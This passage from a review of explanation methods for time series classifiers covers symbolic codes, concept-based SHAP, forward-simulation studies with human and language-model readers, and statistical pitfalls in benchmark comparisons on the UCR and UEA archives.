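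Another argument for codes is that attribution methods agreed more about them than about raw measurements. For perceptrons, the cosine similarity between methods' scores was 0.80 to 0.90 on learned codes and 0.71 to 0.85 on raw measurements. SAX did equally well, with 0.87 to 0.89, so the learned shapes were not necessary for this agreement. However, cosine similarity can be high by chance, averaging about 0.75 for two unrelated lists of random scores between 0 and 1.

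### Similar Subsequence Accuracy

Hahn and colleagues also propose Similar Subsequence Accuracy (SSA), a measure that codes make possible. For each test series, SSA takes the code with the highest attribution and up to two codes after it. It then finds the training series with the same codes in the same position and counts how many have the test series' true label. For each class, it divides the total number of matching labels by the total number of training series found, then averages the results over the classes.

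Suppose the codes highlighted for one satisfactory weld occur in 40 training series, 30 of them satisfactory, and those highlighted for another occur in 200 series, 100 of them satisfactory. The class score pools these counts, giving (30 + 100)/(40 + 200) = 0.54, whereas averaging the two shares would give 0.63. Common patterns therefore affect the score more than rare ones. Longer patterns have fewer matches, so Hahn and colleagues stopped at three codes.

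They present SSA partly as a measure of correctness, meaning how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Their description mentions correctly classified training series, but the published algorithm never checks the classifier's predictions for those series. The classifier affects the score only through the attribution, which selects the part of the series to examine. SSA then compares patterns with true labels, so that step measures a property of the data.

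If the peak and the dip in the earlier heartbeat example were equally typical of infarctions, an attribution that wrongly highlighted the dip for model A would have the same SSA as a correct one. A correct attribution would have a low SSA if the classifier relied on a pattern that is common in every class. Using the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels would tie the measure more closely to the model, but it would still show only which patterns occur with which predictions.

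LIME had the highest SSA for every dataset and classifier. Yet for the perceptron on VQ-VAE codes of the CNC data, it scored −0.02 in the deletion test, slightly worse than random, while plain gradients scored 0.08. LIME had highlighted patterns typical of the class, but deleting them affected the classifier's performance no more than deleting random codes.

SSA can still give a reader useful information about a prediction, for example that a pattern occurred in 40 training series, 30 of them satisfactory. This is useful whether or not the classifier used the pattern.

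### Symbols inside the classifier

TimeSliver, a classifier by Pandey and colleagues, combines symbols with raw measurements. It assigns a symbol to each measurement and slides a window of m points along the series. For each window k, it calculates Zₖᵢ, the share of points with symbol i, and a set of learned features Qₖⱼ. It adds up their products over all windows, Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ ZₖᵢQₖⱼ, and a linear layer turns these sums into class scores. Each window's contribution to Pᵢⱼ is its term ZₖᵢQₖⱼ, and the attribution uses these terms.

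However, the attribution does not exactly account for the class score, because Pandey and colleagues rescale the parts, and the contributions then no longer add up to that score. Rescaling raises AUC-PR from 0.91 to 0.94 on FreqSum, the synthetic task of Turbé and colleagues in which the label depends on two frequencies.

Pandey and colleagues varied the window size on FreqSum. Windows of one point gave poor accuracy and poor attributions. Attributions worsened again with windows longer than ten points, because a long window gets credit even when only a small part of it matters. The best size probably depends on the length of the patterns. Using more than four symbols made little difference.

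Replacing the symbols with a projection of the raw values reduced AUC-PR on FreqSum from 0.94 to 0.66, while accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. Two other ways of assigning symbols did about as well as the original. Pandey and colleagues argue that raw values give too much weight to stretches just because their values are large, whereas symbols record only how often each level occurs. But removing the symbols produces a different classifier, which may use different parts of the planted waves. The lower AUC-PR could therefore come from this change in the classifier as well as from a less faithful attribution.

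Other studies vary what the symbols represent. *Making Time Series Embeddings More Interpretable in Deep Learning* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2023) compares SAX for trends with Symbolic Fourier Approximation for frequency information, using both as inputs to a transformer. *Evaluating Higher-Level and Symbolic Features in Deep Learning on Time Series* (Schwenke, Stückemann and Atzmueller, 2025) combines symbols with higher-level features on a broad selection of UCR and UEA datasets. The evaluation measures classification performance, while the benefit for explanations rests on the argument that such inputs mean more to people.

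### Trend, level and scale

Some patterns have no location. If a classifier responds to a slow rise over the whole series, a point-by-point attribution spreads the effect thinly over every point, and segments divide it too. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, therefore use whole-series properties, which they call concepts, as the players in SHAP. They split a series into six components:

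series = trend + bias + scale × (low frequency + variance × high frequency).

Trend is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, bias is the average level, and scale is the largest remaining swing. Variance describes how the size of the rapid fluctuations changes over time. To remove a concept, C-SHAP replaces it with the same component from a training series, reassembles the series and runs the model. It repeats this with 100 training series and averages the outputs. Six concepts have only 64 combinations, so C-SHAP can calculate the Shapley values exactly.

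For a model that uses a pressure sensor to predict how long a jet engine will last, C-SHAP identified trend as the most important concept. The point-by-point scores for the same prediction showed no clear pattern. For models that use a sensor above the knee to classify people as standing, walking, sitting or lying, bias and scale mattered most. Jutte and colleagues find this reasonable, since the average level reflects the angle of the leg and walking produces larger swings.

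Which concept scores highest depends on the concepts available. For one activity recording, the six-part split gave scale the highest score. Jutte and colleagues explained the same prediction with wavelets, which separate a series into a coarse approximation and finer details. This time the approximation scored highest, and the detail containing the rapid swings scored low. They suggest that the wavelet split divides the amplitude among several components, so none of them represents scale. Both explanations may accurately describe how the model responds to the components they name.

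Exact Shapley values still have the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because a series that combines one person's average level with another's fluctuations may be unlike any real movement. Jutte and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they made sense, without a deletion test or known answers, and called for studies with users. Data in which the classes differ only in slope would provide a known answer for trend, the concept that point-by-point scores missed.

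## Tests with human and language-model readers

Deletion tests, loyalty and retraining do not involve a reader, so they cannot show whether an explanation helps anyone learn how the classifier behaves. Forward simulation tests this directly. Researchers show a reader some explanations, then present new series and ask which label the classifier gave to each. The score is the share of answers that match the classifier's labels, even when those labels are wrong. If the classifier labelled a healthy heartbeat "infarction", the right answer is "infarction". The reader acts as a surrogate for the classifier, and the score measures the reader's fidelity to it.

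Many user studies instead measure whether people like an explanation. In *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) used a language model to turn attributions for a classifier of human movements into short texts. Experts and non-experts preferred these texts to ones built from fixed templates, and rated them clearer and more helpful. Pourghasem first had to rework the prompts because the language model was adding claims from its general knowledge of movement sensors. A text with an invented claim can still be clear and pleasant to read, so clarity ratings would not expose the claim. Ratings are useful because people ignore explanations they cannot follow, but ratings do not measure whether a reader can predict the classifier's output.

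### Prototypes, counterfactuals and probing

In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues ran a forward simulation with 65 volunteers, all informatics students or researchers. They used three two-class datasets of 24-hour curves (ItalyPowerDemand, Chinatown and Car Charging). Car Charging records power demand at a charging station on weekdays and weekends. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and picked three prototypes per class.

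The volunteers were randomly divided into three groups. The first saw only the prototypes. The second also saw a counterfactual for each one. The third could change any point on a prototype and watch the network's label, its confidence and the counterfactual update. Everyone then guessed the network's labels for ten real series per dataset and could not look back at the prototypes.

| Shown to readers | ItalyPowerDemand | Chinatown | Car Charging | All |
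|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| The same, with probing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

The non-experts did not measurably benefit from probing the network. Those who could probe it did slightly better than the second group on one dataset and worse on the other two. The extra information may have done harm, but this is less certain. If the published spreads are standard deviations between sessions, the six-point gap between the first and third groups is about two standard errors, and the evidence is weaker still because most people contributed three sessions.

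Håvardstun and colleagues offer several explanations. Non-experts may not know what to do with counterfactuals and probing. Someone with a rule of thumb that works 80% of the time may also drop it after finding exceptions, and then do worse. The third group may also have put little effort into probing, since they spent an average of 966 seconds on all three datasets, only 12 seconds more than the group that had nothing to probe. But within the third group, people who took longer were not clearly more accurate.

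The test may also have missed a benefit of moving points by hand. Users who do this create artificial curves and learn how the network treats them, but all the test questions used real series, where that knowledge may seldom matter.

The overall score of 66.7% is well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but 50% is too low a baseline for Chinatown. Weekdays make up 259 of its 363 series, and the network was at least 96% accurate, so a reader who always answered "weekday" would have matched the network's predictions about 70% of the time. (The paper prints these counts beside ItalyPowerDemand, apparently because two rows were swapped.) The readers' 79% on Chinatown is therefore less impressive than it looks, although they had seen equal numbers of prototypes from each class and had no reason to favour one answer.

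### Rules written by a language model

Prototypes leave readers to work out how the classes differ. In the 2026 paper *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues prompted the language model GPT 5.1 to put the difference into words. They gave it plots of three prototypes per class, chosen and labelled according to a MiniRocket classifier's predictions. They requested short rules with one idea each, and allowed loose terms such as "plateau" as well as numbers.

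For Chinatown, the best rules cover only the start of the curve. One class begins at about 0.1 or higher and then drops by at least 0.15, while the other begins near zero and stays almost flat. The rules for ECG200 are harder to apply. They distinguish a slow recovery after an early valley from a fast one, and then describe what the curve often does near the end.

Twenty computer science graduate students or people with similar training took part in the forward simulation. Each participant worked on one dataset with prototypes only and the other with prototypes and rules, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every answer.

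| | Match with classifier, prototypes | Match, with rules | Confidence, prototypes | Confidence, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 79.8% | 93.0% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| ECG200 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The paper gives the confidence figures for ECG200, and the Chinatown figures can be calculated from the overall averages. Rules helped a good deal on Chinatown but hardly at all on ECG200.

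Martí-Pérez and colleagues also compare each participant's two scores. Thirteen people did better with rules and three did worse, with a p-value of 0.017. Each person's two scores come from different datasets, so these counts don't show that rules helped 13 people. In the table's averages, the ten people who had rules for Chinatown scored 16 points higher there than on ECG200 without rules. The ten who had rules for ECG200 scored half a point lower there than on Chinatown without rules. Averaging the two groups removes the difference between the datasets and leaves a gain of nearly eight points, almost all of it from Chinatown.

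The participants also received the best of three sets of rules for each dataset, so a typical set might help less. On ECG200, repeated runs produced rules with rather different meanings. In interviews, people complained mainly about vague words such as "often" and "tends to", which did not help with borderline curves. Participants who were used to reading time series plots scored higher, but familiarity with machine learning made no visible difference.

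### Confidence without understanding

On ECG200, rules raised readers' confidence by about one and a half points on a five-point scale but raised their agreement with the classifier by only two percentage points. A study that asked only for ratings would have counted these rules as a success. With rules, readers were more confident about ECG200 than about Chinatown, although they were wrong three times as often on ECG200. Different people did the two tasks, so some of that contrast may come from differences between the readers. Martí-Pérez and colleagues warn that in high-stakes use such explanations could make people overconfident about ambiguous cases.

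Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, measured both ratings and performance for models that forecast values instead of choosing classes. Their method explains a model through a small set of examples, chosen to be important and different from one another. They compared it with ProtoDash, a general method for choosing representative examples. They recruited 103 participants, mainly science and engineering students. Participants saw six examples of a simple model's forecasts of share prices, then answered four questions, each asking them to pick that model's forecast from three candidates.

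Participants shown INSIGHTS examples answered correctly 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those shown ProtoDash examples and 33% expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). INSIGHTS users found the explanation more complete (p = 0.03) and the task less demanding (p = 0.04), but most of the other ratings did not differ significantly. The advantage in performance came from two of the four questions, and confirming this pattern would require a larger set of questions.

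The same researchers interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that forecasts heart rate. The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy after seeing each of three sets of examples, including a randomly chosen one, so asking about trust did not distinguish the sets. Random examples rarely led to any observation about the model's behaviour, while the INSIGHTS examples prompted comments on oscillations, trends and sudden events. One clinician noticed that the model relied heavily on the last three readings, which was consistent with how it was built.

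### Language models as stand-in readers

Human readers are slow and expensive to recruit, so some researchers use a language model instead. In their comparison of simplification algorithms, Marti-Perez and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 four simplified prototypes from each of two classes. They asked it to label 50 simplified test series, in batches of ten, and counted how often its label matched the one their convolutional network (CNN) had given the original series. They repeated this at different levels of simplification. They mention eight two-class datasets but list 11.

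On average, the best score for each dataset was 0.82, reached with 39% of the points kept. Scores were lower for very coarse versions and for the full series. Marti-Perez and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because a coarse curve lacks information and a detailed one makes the important features hard to find.

The figure of 0.82 is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best level for each dataset after seeing the results. This favours lucky scores, as does choosing the best of many class tables. With 50 test series, a score has a standard error of five or six percentage points. A lucky peak would also usually lie between the two extremes, because most levels do. Still, scores dropped at both extremes on almost every dataset, and chance alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

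The best levels are not especially simple. On ECG200, GPT-4.1 scored highest (0.86) with 53 segments, whereas 12 segments are enough for 95% loyalty with the same algorithm. Loyalty on ECG200 was high over the whole range tested, so the CNN could still classify coarse curves that GPT-4.1 got wrong. A simplification can therefore keep its label without being easy to read. But 53 segments are far more than a person can take in at once, so this level is unlikely to be best for people.

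Røkholt used a smaller language model, gpt-5-nano, to compare ways of teaching a reader about the classifier of car-charging sessions. Røkholt tested the model before and after showing it the teaching examples, and compared the results with those of a baseline group. The exams contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions, so the model could not score well by always giving the same answer. The form and order of the examples both affected the later score. Røkholt cautions against treating these results as evidence of how humans learn, because a language model's weights do not change during the lesson.

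### A plot that is hard for a model and easy for people

Martí-Pérez and colleagues tested their rules on both people and GPT 5.1. They compared the results with human scores from a test added in a later version of the simplification study. In that test, too, participants saw unsimplified prototypes and labelled ten new series.

| Dataset | Classes | People, prototypes | GPT 5.1, prototypes | GPT 5.1, rules |
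|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 2 | 66% | 70% | 97% |
| UMD | 3 | 96% | 38% | 92% |
| ECG200 | 2 | 72% | 70% | 67% |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 2 | 72% | 58% | 57% |

UMD was the easiest dataset for people and the hardest for GPT 5.1, which scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The plots contained the necessary information, since people found it, and GPT 5.1 could find it too when the prompt made it write down the differences first. Its failure with the prototypes was therefore a weakness in how it compared pictures, and would have been a poor guide to human difficulty. Anyone who relied on GPT 5.1 would also have overestimated how much rules help people. Rules raised its score on UMD by 54 points, but people already matched the classifier 96% of the time, so they could gain at most four points.

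Human scores also vary between studies. With Chinatown prototypes, people scored 66% in this comparison and about 80% in the other two studies. The classifiers, test series and participants differed, so a ten-point gap between people and a language model may mean little. The gap on UMD is much too large to be explained by such differences.

A language model's success is more informative than its failure. GPT 5.1 scored 97% using the Chinatown rules, so the rules must contain enough information to separate the classes. People scored 93% with the best of these rule sets. However, GPT 5.1 both wrote and applied the rules, and it may understand its own phrasing better than a person would. On ECG200, people with rules scored 79% while the language model averaged 67%, so its score understated how well people could use the rules. Newer language models may read plots much better, which would change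 such results even if the explanations and the people stayed the same. Language models are therefore useful for discarding rules that convey nothing, but only tests with people can show which of the remaining rules are readable.

### Correct guesses without knowledge of the classifier

A reader can also match a classifier's labels without having learned anything about the classifier. In the earlier example, model A labels eight of ten heartbeats correctly. A cardiologist who ignored the explanations and gave the true diagnosis each time would match A on those eight and score 80%. Only the other two heartbeats, A's false alarms, would test whether the reader understands A.

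Accurate classifiers misclassify very few series. MiniRocket was 98% accurate on Chinatown, so only about one participant in five would see at least one misclassified series among ten random ones. The labels of its prototypes also almost match the true classes, so readers are learning the task from six examples, much as a new model does in a retraining test.

The rules that people and programs have found for Chinatown support this view. Telle and colleagues described their network with a rule about how far the count falls in the first five hours. Håvardstun and colleagues' participants most often mentioned a sharp dip at the start, and GPT 5.1 wrote almost the same thing about MiniRocket. These are three separately trained classifiers, and MiniRocket works differently from the other two. The most likely reason they agree is that weekdays and weekends differ at that point in the data, so any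 accurate classifier's labels will follow the difference, whichever measurements it uses.

Car Charging is the exception. The network was only 57% accurate on it, whereas always answering "weekday" would be right 74% of the time. Knowing how weekends differ from weekdays does little to help readers predict such a network, and they had their lowest score here, 58%. This fits the idea that their success elsewhere came mostly from the data, but the network may also have learned something too irregular for six prototypes to convey.

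In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 14 control-room operators in mining and paper pulp production. They covered a model's forecast with paper, left the explanations visible and asked the operators to point to where the forecast would go. Of the 13 operators in the reported counts, only four used the explanations. The other nine looked at the sensors they normally rely on and predicted the process rather than the forecast. If the process and the forecast had moved together, those nine would have scored well and their success would have been credited to the explanations.

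Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden cases between correct and incorrect forecasts. For a classifier, that means including many series that it gets wrong, so that readers can't score highly just by knowing the true classes. Testing people before they see any explanation, as Røkholt did with language models, would also show how much they could already guess. The share-price task of Eini Porat and colleagues partly solves the problem, because all three candidate forecasts concern the same shares and readers can't identify the model just by knowing the market. Researchers could do something similar for classifiers by choosing series on which two equally accurate classifiers disagree.

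Models A and C from the heartbeat example agree on the label of every beat, so none of these changes would separate them. A reader who believed that A used the later dip, as C does, instead of the first peak would still predict all of A's labels. The test would need altered heartbeats to reveal the mistake, such as ones with the peak changed and the dip left alone. Håvardstun and colleagues' probing tool let users make such curves during training, but the questions that followed contained only real ones.

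## Benchmark comparisons on the UCR and UEA archives

Tests with readers are expensive, so each one covers only a few datasets. Automatic tests can cover dozens of datasets, which researchers usually take from the UCR and UEA archives. A method that does well on many datasets seems a safer choice than one that does well on two or three, but this depends on which datasets the researchers include and how they combine the results.

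### What the archives contain

The 128 UCR datasets come from many sources, including heart monitors, food spectra, household electrical devices, and outlines of leaves and bones traced from images. Their series range in length from 15 to about 2,700 points. The UEA archive adds multivariate recordings, such as the arm gestures in NATOPS. Every series has a class label, but in general nobody has recorded which points distinguish the classes. Known-answer tests are therefore rarely possible, and most comparisons use some form of deletion test.

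The fixed training and test sets vary greatly in size. According to *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026), FordB has 81.8% of its series in the training set, while FreezerSmallTrain has 1.0%. Coffee has only 28 test series, so one changed label moves the accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Class proportions can also differ between the two sets. *Timage* (2019) gives the example of Chinatown, which has ten training series for each class but 95 test series for one class and 250 for the other.

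In 2018, Dau and colleagues swapped the training and test sets of 14 datasets in the archive, including FordA, FordB and seven sets of finger-bone outlines, to undo an accidental reversal in 2015. Results on these datasets from before and after the correction are not directly comparable. The archive has no separate validation sets, as *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) points out. But Marti-Perez and colleagues mention predefined validation sets, so it is unclear which series they used to choose their type of classifier.

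Normalisation also varies between datasets. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) reports that every series in the first 85 UCR datasets was already normalised, but that this is not true of some of the 43 newer ones. A deletion test that replaces values with zero can therefore be mild on one dataset and extreme on another, because zero is the average value in a normalised series but means no pedestrians in a series of raw pedestrian counts.

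### Nine methods on six datasets

In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) compared nine attribution methods on NATOPS and five UCR datasets. They trained two types of convolutional network on each dataset and scored the attributions on five properties. A sixth property, whether the attribution falls in the right place, requires labelled time steps, so they measured it on a different dataset that has them. They ran 729 experiments in total.

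GradCAM takes its scores from the network's last convolutional layer, so it marks broad regions. Guided GradCAM refines these regions with gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

| Property | Meaning of a high score | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Replacing the top-ranked points lowers the probability | GradCAM, Guided GradCAM | Integrated Gradients |
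| Sanity | Randomising the network's weights changes the attribution | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP | LRP, Guided GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation |
| Class sensitivity | The most and least likely classes have different attributions | GradCAM | Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation |
| Robustness | Slight noise in the input hardly changes the attribution | LRP, GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, KernelSHAP | Gradients, LIME, SmoothGrad |
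| Stability | Series of the same class have similar attributions | Guided GradCAM | SmoothGrad, LIME, KernelSHAP |

No method did well on every measure. Guided GradCAM was among the best on faithfulness, robustness and stability, but its attributions often stayed similar when Löffler and colleagues randomised the network. An attribution that hardly depends on what the network has learned can easily be stable. The faithfulness result also depended on how they deleted points. When they replaced a whole stretch around the top-ranked point, GradCAM and Guided GradCAM scored comparatively low.

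The scores for the properties were almost uncorrelated, so averaging them would mean little. Löffler and colleagues instead recommend using them as successive filters, starting with faithfulness and sanity. For one network on FordB, this left plain gradients and LIME. However, a random attribution scored 0.57 on faithfulness for that network, and it also did well on sanity because random scores change every time. Löffler and colleagues take this as a sign that the faithfulness of the other methods is not entirely reliable, so passing both filters is weak evidence.

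Scores varied much more between datasets than between the two types of network. The relative standing of the methods stayed similar after adjusting for these differences, which suggests that some datasets are harder for every method to explain. Faithfulness scores also differed greatly on FordA between networks trained with different kinds of regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting), although their accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other. A score for one trained network may therefore not hold for another with the same accuracy on the same dataset.

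### A benchmark without archive data

*XTSC-Bench* is a software package for comparing explanation methods. Its own comparison uses synthetic data because they have a known answer and supply natural replacement values. It applies nine attribution methods and two counterfactual methods to a convolutional and a recurrent network. The results are averaged over all datasets and networks. No method was consistently better than plain gradients or occlusion, and LEFTIST, an adaptation of LIME to time series, was the least faithful.

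For scores that compare an attribution with the planted pattern, the average over these datasets depends partly on the mix of pattern sizes. The pattern fills over 35% of some series and less than 5% of others, and even an uninformative attribution scores higher when the pattern is larger. This could also explain why the scores in *XTSC-Bench* fell as the patterns became smaller. Correcting each score for chance before averaging, as AUC-PR′ does, would reduce the effect of pattern size on the average.

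### Referee classifiers

*Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) presents AMEE, a framework that recommends an attribution method for a given dataset. It is designed to make deletion tests less dependent on a single replacement rule or classifier. AMEE replaces the top-ranked 10% of points in each test series, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. The replacement is either a mean or random noise, calculated from the whole dataset or from the same time step in all series, which gives four rules.

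Other classifiers, called referees, then label the altered series. The five candidates include a nearest-neighbour classifier, a deep network (ResNet) and ROCKET, which uses random convolutions. A candidate normally becomes a referee if its accuracy is at least the average for the five. When that average is above 90%, an accuracy of 90% is enough.

For each referee and replacement rule, AMEE calculates the area under the curve of falling accuracy. It rescales the areas so that the best attribution method gets 0 and the worst gets 1. For example, areas of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 become 0, 0.5 and 1. AMEE then averages these values over all referees and rules, rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1 again, and subtracts each from 1. The final score is called explanation power, and higher is better.

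Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on 10 synthetic datasets and 15 real ones, which they describe as UCR datasets. Le Nguyen and colleagues developed MrSEQL, a linear model over symbol strings. The averages for the synthetic data are calculated from the published scores.

| Attribution | Synthetic, average | Real, average | Real datasets where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
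| SHAP for ROCKET | 0.82 | 0.84 | 7 |
| SHAP for MrSEQL | 0.56 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.56 | 2 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 2 |
| LIME for MrSEQL | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0 |
| LIME for ROCKET | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Weights of a ridge classifier | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Weights of MrSEQL | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0 |

The ridge classifier's weights had the highest average on synthetic data but were hardly better than random on real data. The synthetic datasets came from the collection by Ismail and colleagues, and a linear model that ignores time does well on such data, as Serramazza and colleagues also found. A ranking on such data may therefore not apply to recordings of heartbeats or movements.

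### What the referees measure

Using several referees and replacement rules corrected some errors. On the hardest synthetic dataset, an attribution that marked exactly the planted region ranked sixth with a single replacement rule but first when Nguyen and colleagues combined all four. An accurate classifier can still be an unreliable referee. On recordings of people jumping, a ResNet referee with 92% accuracy ranked the random attribution first, although experts could say which part of the jump mattered. The other referees outweighed this result.

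However, AMEE does not test whether an attribution is faithful to the classifier it explains. If that classifier uses the first peak of a heartbeat and most referees use a later dip, a correct attribution will score low. This may explain why the weights of MrSEQL scored below random on nine of the 15 real datasets. Those weights determine MrSEQL's labels, so they should be among the most faithful explanations in the comparison, although giving each point a single positive score loses some information. Nguyen and colleagues describe their measure as informativeness, the capacity to influence classifiers in general. AMEE is therefore better suited to finding the parts of the data that distinguish the classes than to explaining a particular classifier.

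The results for three datasets could be compared with expert knowledge. In Coffee, a spectral region associated with chlorogenic acid separates Arabica from Robusta beans, and the three highest-ranked attributions all marked regions that chemists consider informative. This agreement supports AMEE as a test of informativeness, but it is evidence about which regions distinguish the beans, not about which regions any particular classifier uses.

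Explanation power also depends on which methods are compared. On GunPoint, the random attribution scored 0.81 because LIME for ROCKET did much worse and set the bottom of the scale. Without LIME for ROCKET, the lowest score would be the ridge weights' 0.56. Repeating only the last rescaling would then lower the random attribution's score to about 0.57, although the attribution itself had not changed. Rescaling also treats small and large differences alike. If the areas range from 0.50 to 0.80 on one dataset and from 0.900 to 0.905 on another, the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0 on both.

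### Datasets that studies leave out

Few studies of explanations use a whole archive. *XTSC-Bench* lists the original evaluations of nine explanation methods, and at least four of these evaluations used only a subset of the UCR or UEA datasets. The reasons are often practical. For example, the 28-dataset study of simplification limited series to 200 points to keep the running time down. The limit does not fully explain the selection, because *TimePoint* lists three other datasets with series under this limit (ECG5000, ECGFiveDays and ChlorineConcentration) that are not among the 28.

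Schwenke and Atzmueller set a limit of 500 points and one day of computing for each setting, which left 37 of 85 candidate datasets. Six settings per dataset would have made 222 runs, but only 170 finished. As a result, the average for one setting covers 32 datasets, while the average for another covers only 22. Two settings can therefore differ partly because their averages cover different datasets.

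Both limits exclude long series, which need compact explanations the most. A reader can look at all 96 points of a heartbeat, but not at all 2,000 points of a machine recording. Results on long series could be better or worse than the published ones. A long, smooth curve might need no more segments than a short one, so its explanation would keep a much smaller share of the points, while a long recording with many events might need hundreds of segments. The 28 datasets don't show which case is more common.

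### Datasets that belong together

Ten of the 28 datasets are outlines of finger bones, all 80 points long. Nine of them cover three bones with three kinds of label each, and the tenth combines bones. Two of the four datasets behind the study's strongest result are different labellings of the same GunPoint recordings. A method that suits one of these datasets will probably suit the related ones, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated datasets.

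The overlap hardly affects the study's overall average. Based on the published segment counts, Optimal Simplification keeps about 23% of the points on average at 95% loyalty. Counting the ten finger-bone datasets as one and the two GunPoint datasets as another raises this to about 25%. The overlap matters more for subgroups, because these two families make up six of the 11 two-class datasets and 11 of the 22 non-stationary ones. Comparisons between types of data are therefore partly comparisons between finger-bone datasets and the rest.

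Counting related datasets separately can also make a chance result look significant. Suppose method P beats method Q on all ten finger-bone datasets and on ten of the other 18. A sign test compares these 20 wins out of 28 with flips of a fair coin, which would give a result at least this uneven 3.6% of the time. Most researchers would call that significant. If the finger-bone datasets are counted as one, P has 11 wins out of 19. A result at least this uneven occurs 65% of the time by chance, so it is not evidence that P is better.

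### Means and ranks

Even when datasets are unrelated, averaging scores across them can hide that two methods suit different data. The scores in this table are invented, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Points per series | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 96 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean score | | 0.42 | 0.46 |
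| Mean rank | | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Q has the higher mean, although P is better on four of the five datasets. P has the better mean rank, but ranking gives a lead of 0.05 the same weight as one of 0.40. Neither figure shows that P is better for the short series and Q for the long one. In a study limited to series of up to 200 points, P would have been better on every dataset. A mean over classes can hide a reversal in the same way, which is why Baer and colleagues recommend separate scores for each class.

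Ranks are useful when scores have different scales on different datasets, because they prevent any single dataset from dominating. But they depend on which other methods are included. Suppose a researcher adds four methods that fall between P and Q on dataset 5 and below both on the others. P drops from second to sixth on dataset 5, and its mean rank goes from 1.2 to 2.0. Q stays at 1.8 and is now ahead, although neither method's scores have changed. Comparing two methods directly on each dataset avoids this problem.

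In the AMEE results, Integrated Gradients and LIME for MrSEQL have nearly the same average score on the 15 real datasets, 0.56 and 0.55, but they do well on different datasets. On the jumping data, Integrated Gradients scored 0.00 and LIME for MrSEQL scored 0.99. On one set of recordings from a robot dog, Integrated Gradients scored 1.00 and LIME for MrSEQL scored 0.45. The averages are therefore little help in choosing between the two methods for a particular dataset.

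In a direct comparison on AMEE's 15 datasets, SHAP for ROCKET beat the random attribution on 14, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. It beat SHAP for MrSEQL on only ten (sign test, p = 0.30), so the order of the two best methods is uncertain. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the datasets are not fully independent, as four are of heartbeats and two are from the robot dog.

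### Filtering by accuracy

Researchers often leave out classifiers that perform poorly. *XTSC-Bench* keeps only those with an accuracy above 90%, because a poor classifier may not have learned the planted pattern. This minimum makes sense for a known-answer test, which assumes that the classifier uses the pattern. It is less necessary for a deletion test based on the classifier's own probabilities, since an explanation can be faithful to a bad classifier and help someone find out why it is bad. Löffler and colleagues set no minimum, and their networks for ElectricDevices had an accuracy of only about 68%.

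Filtering runs by accuracy can also reverse a comparison. Schwenke and Atzmueller chose their 38 better runs by the accuracy of the transformers trained on symbols rather than those trained on the original measurements. The figures for the remaining runs can be calculated from the other two rows.

| Runs | Accuracy, measurements | Accuracy, symbols |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 38 with symbol accuracy above 75% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
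| Other 132 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The original measurements have a small lead overall, but symbols lead by six percentage points in the selected runs. The selection favours symbols because it keeps runs in which the symbol version happened to train well, regardless of how the measurement version did. Selecting runs by accuracy on the original measurements would probably have favoured the measurements instead. A fairer filter would use the average accuracy of both versions, or the accuracy of a separate model outside the comparison.

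### Newer archives

Several newer collections could reduce the dependence on a few familiar datasets. *MONSTER* (2025) provides much larger univariate and multivariate datasets, and warns that models that lead on the UCR and UEA archives may not do as well on real problems with more data. Middlehurst and colleagues, who enlarged the UEA archive, also list 30 new univariate datasets, 30 collections of brain recordings, and Rehab-Pile, which has 39 classification datasets of people doing rehabilitation exercises. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) is about what the UCR tasks require of a classifier, which also matters for judging whether an explanation is plausible.

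The three comparisons above used the UCR and UEA archives or synthetic data. The more recent studies discussed in earlier sections still mostly use UCR datasets, hospital records or purpose-built data. Papadeas and colleagues included much longer series than usual, but only five datasets. *CoLaX* (2026), which introduces a new explanation method, reports a robustness test on four datasets. After each series was shifted slightly in time, the overlap between the highest-ranked points before and after was 0.72 on average, although the full rankings had a correlation of 0.96. Some loss of overlap is expected because a correct attribution should move with the pattern.

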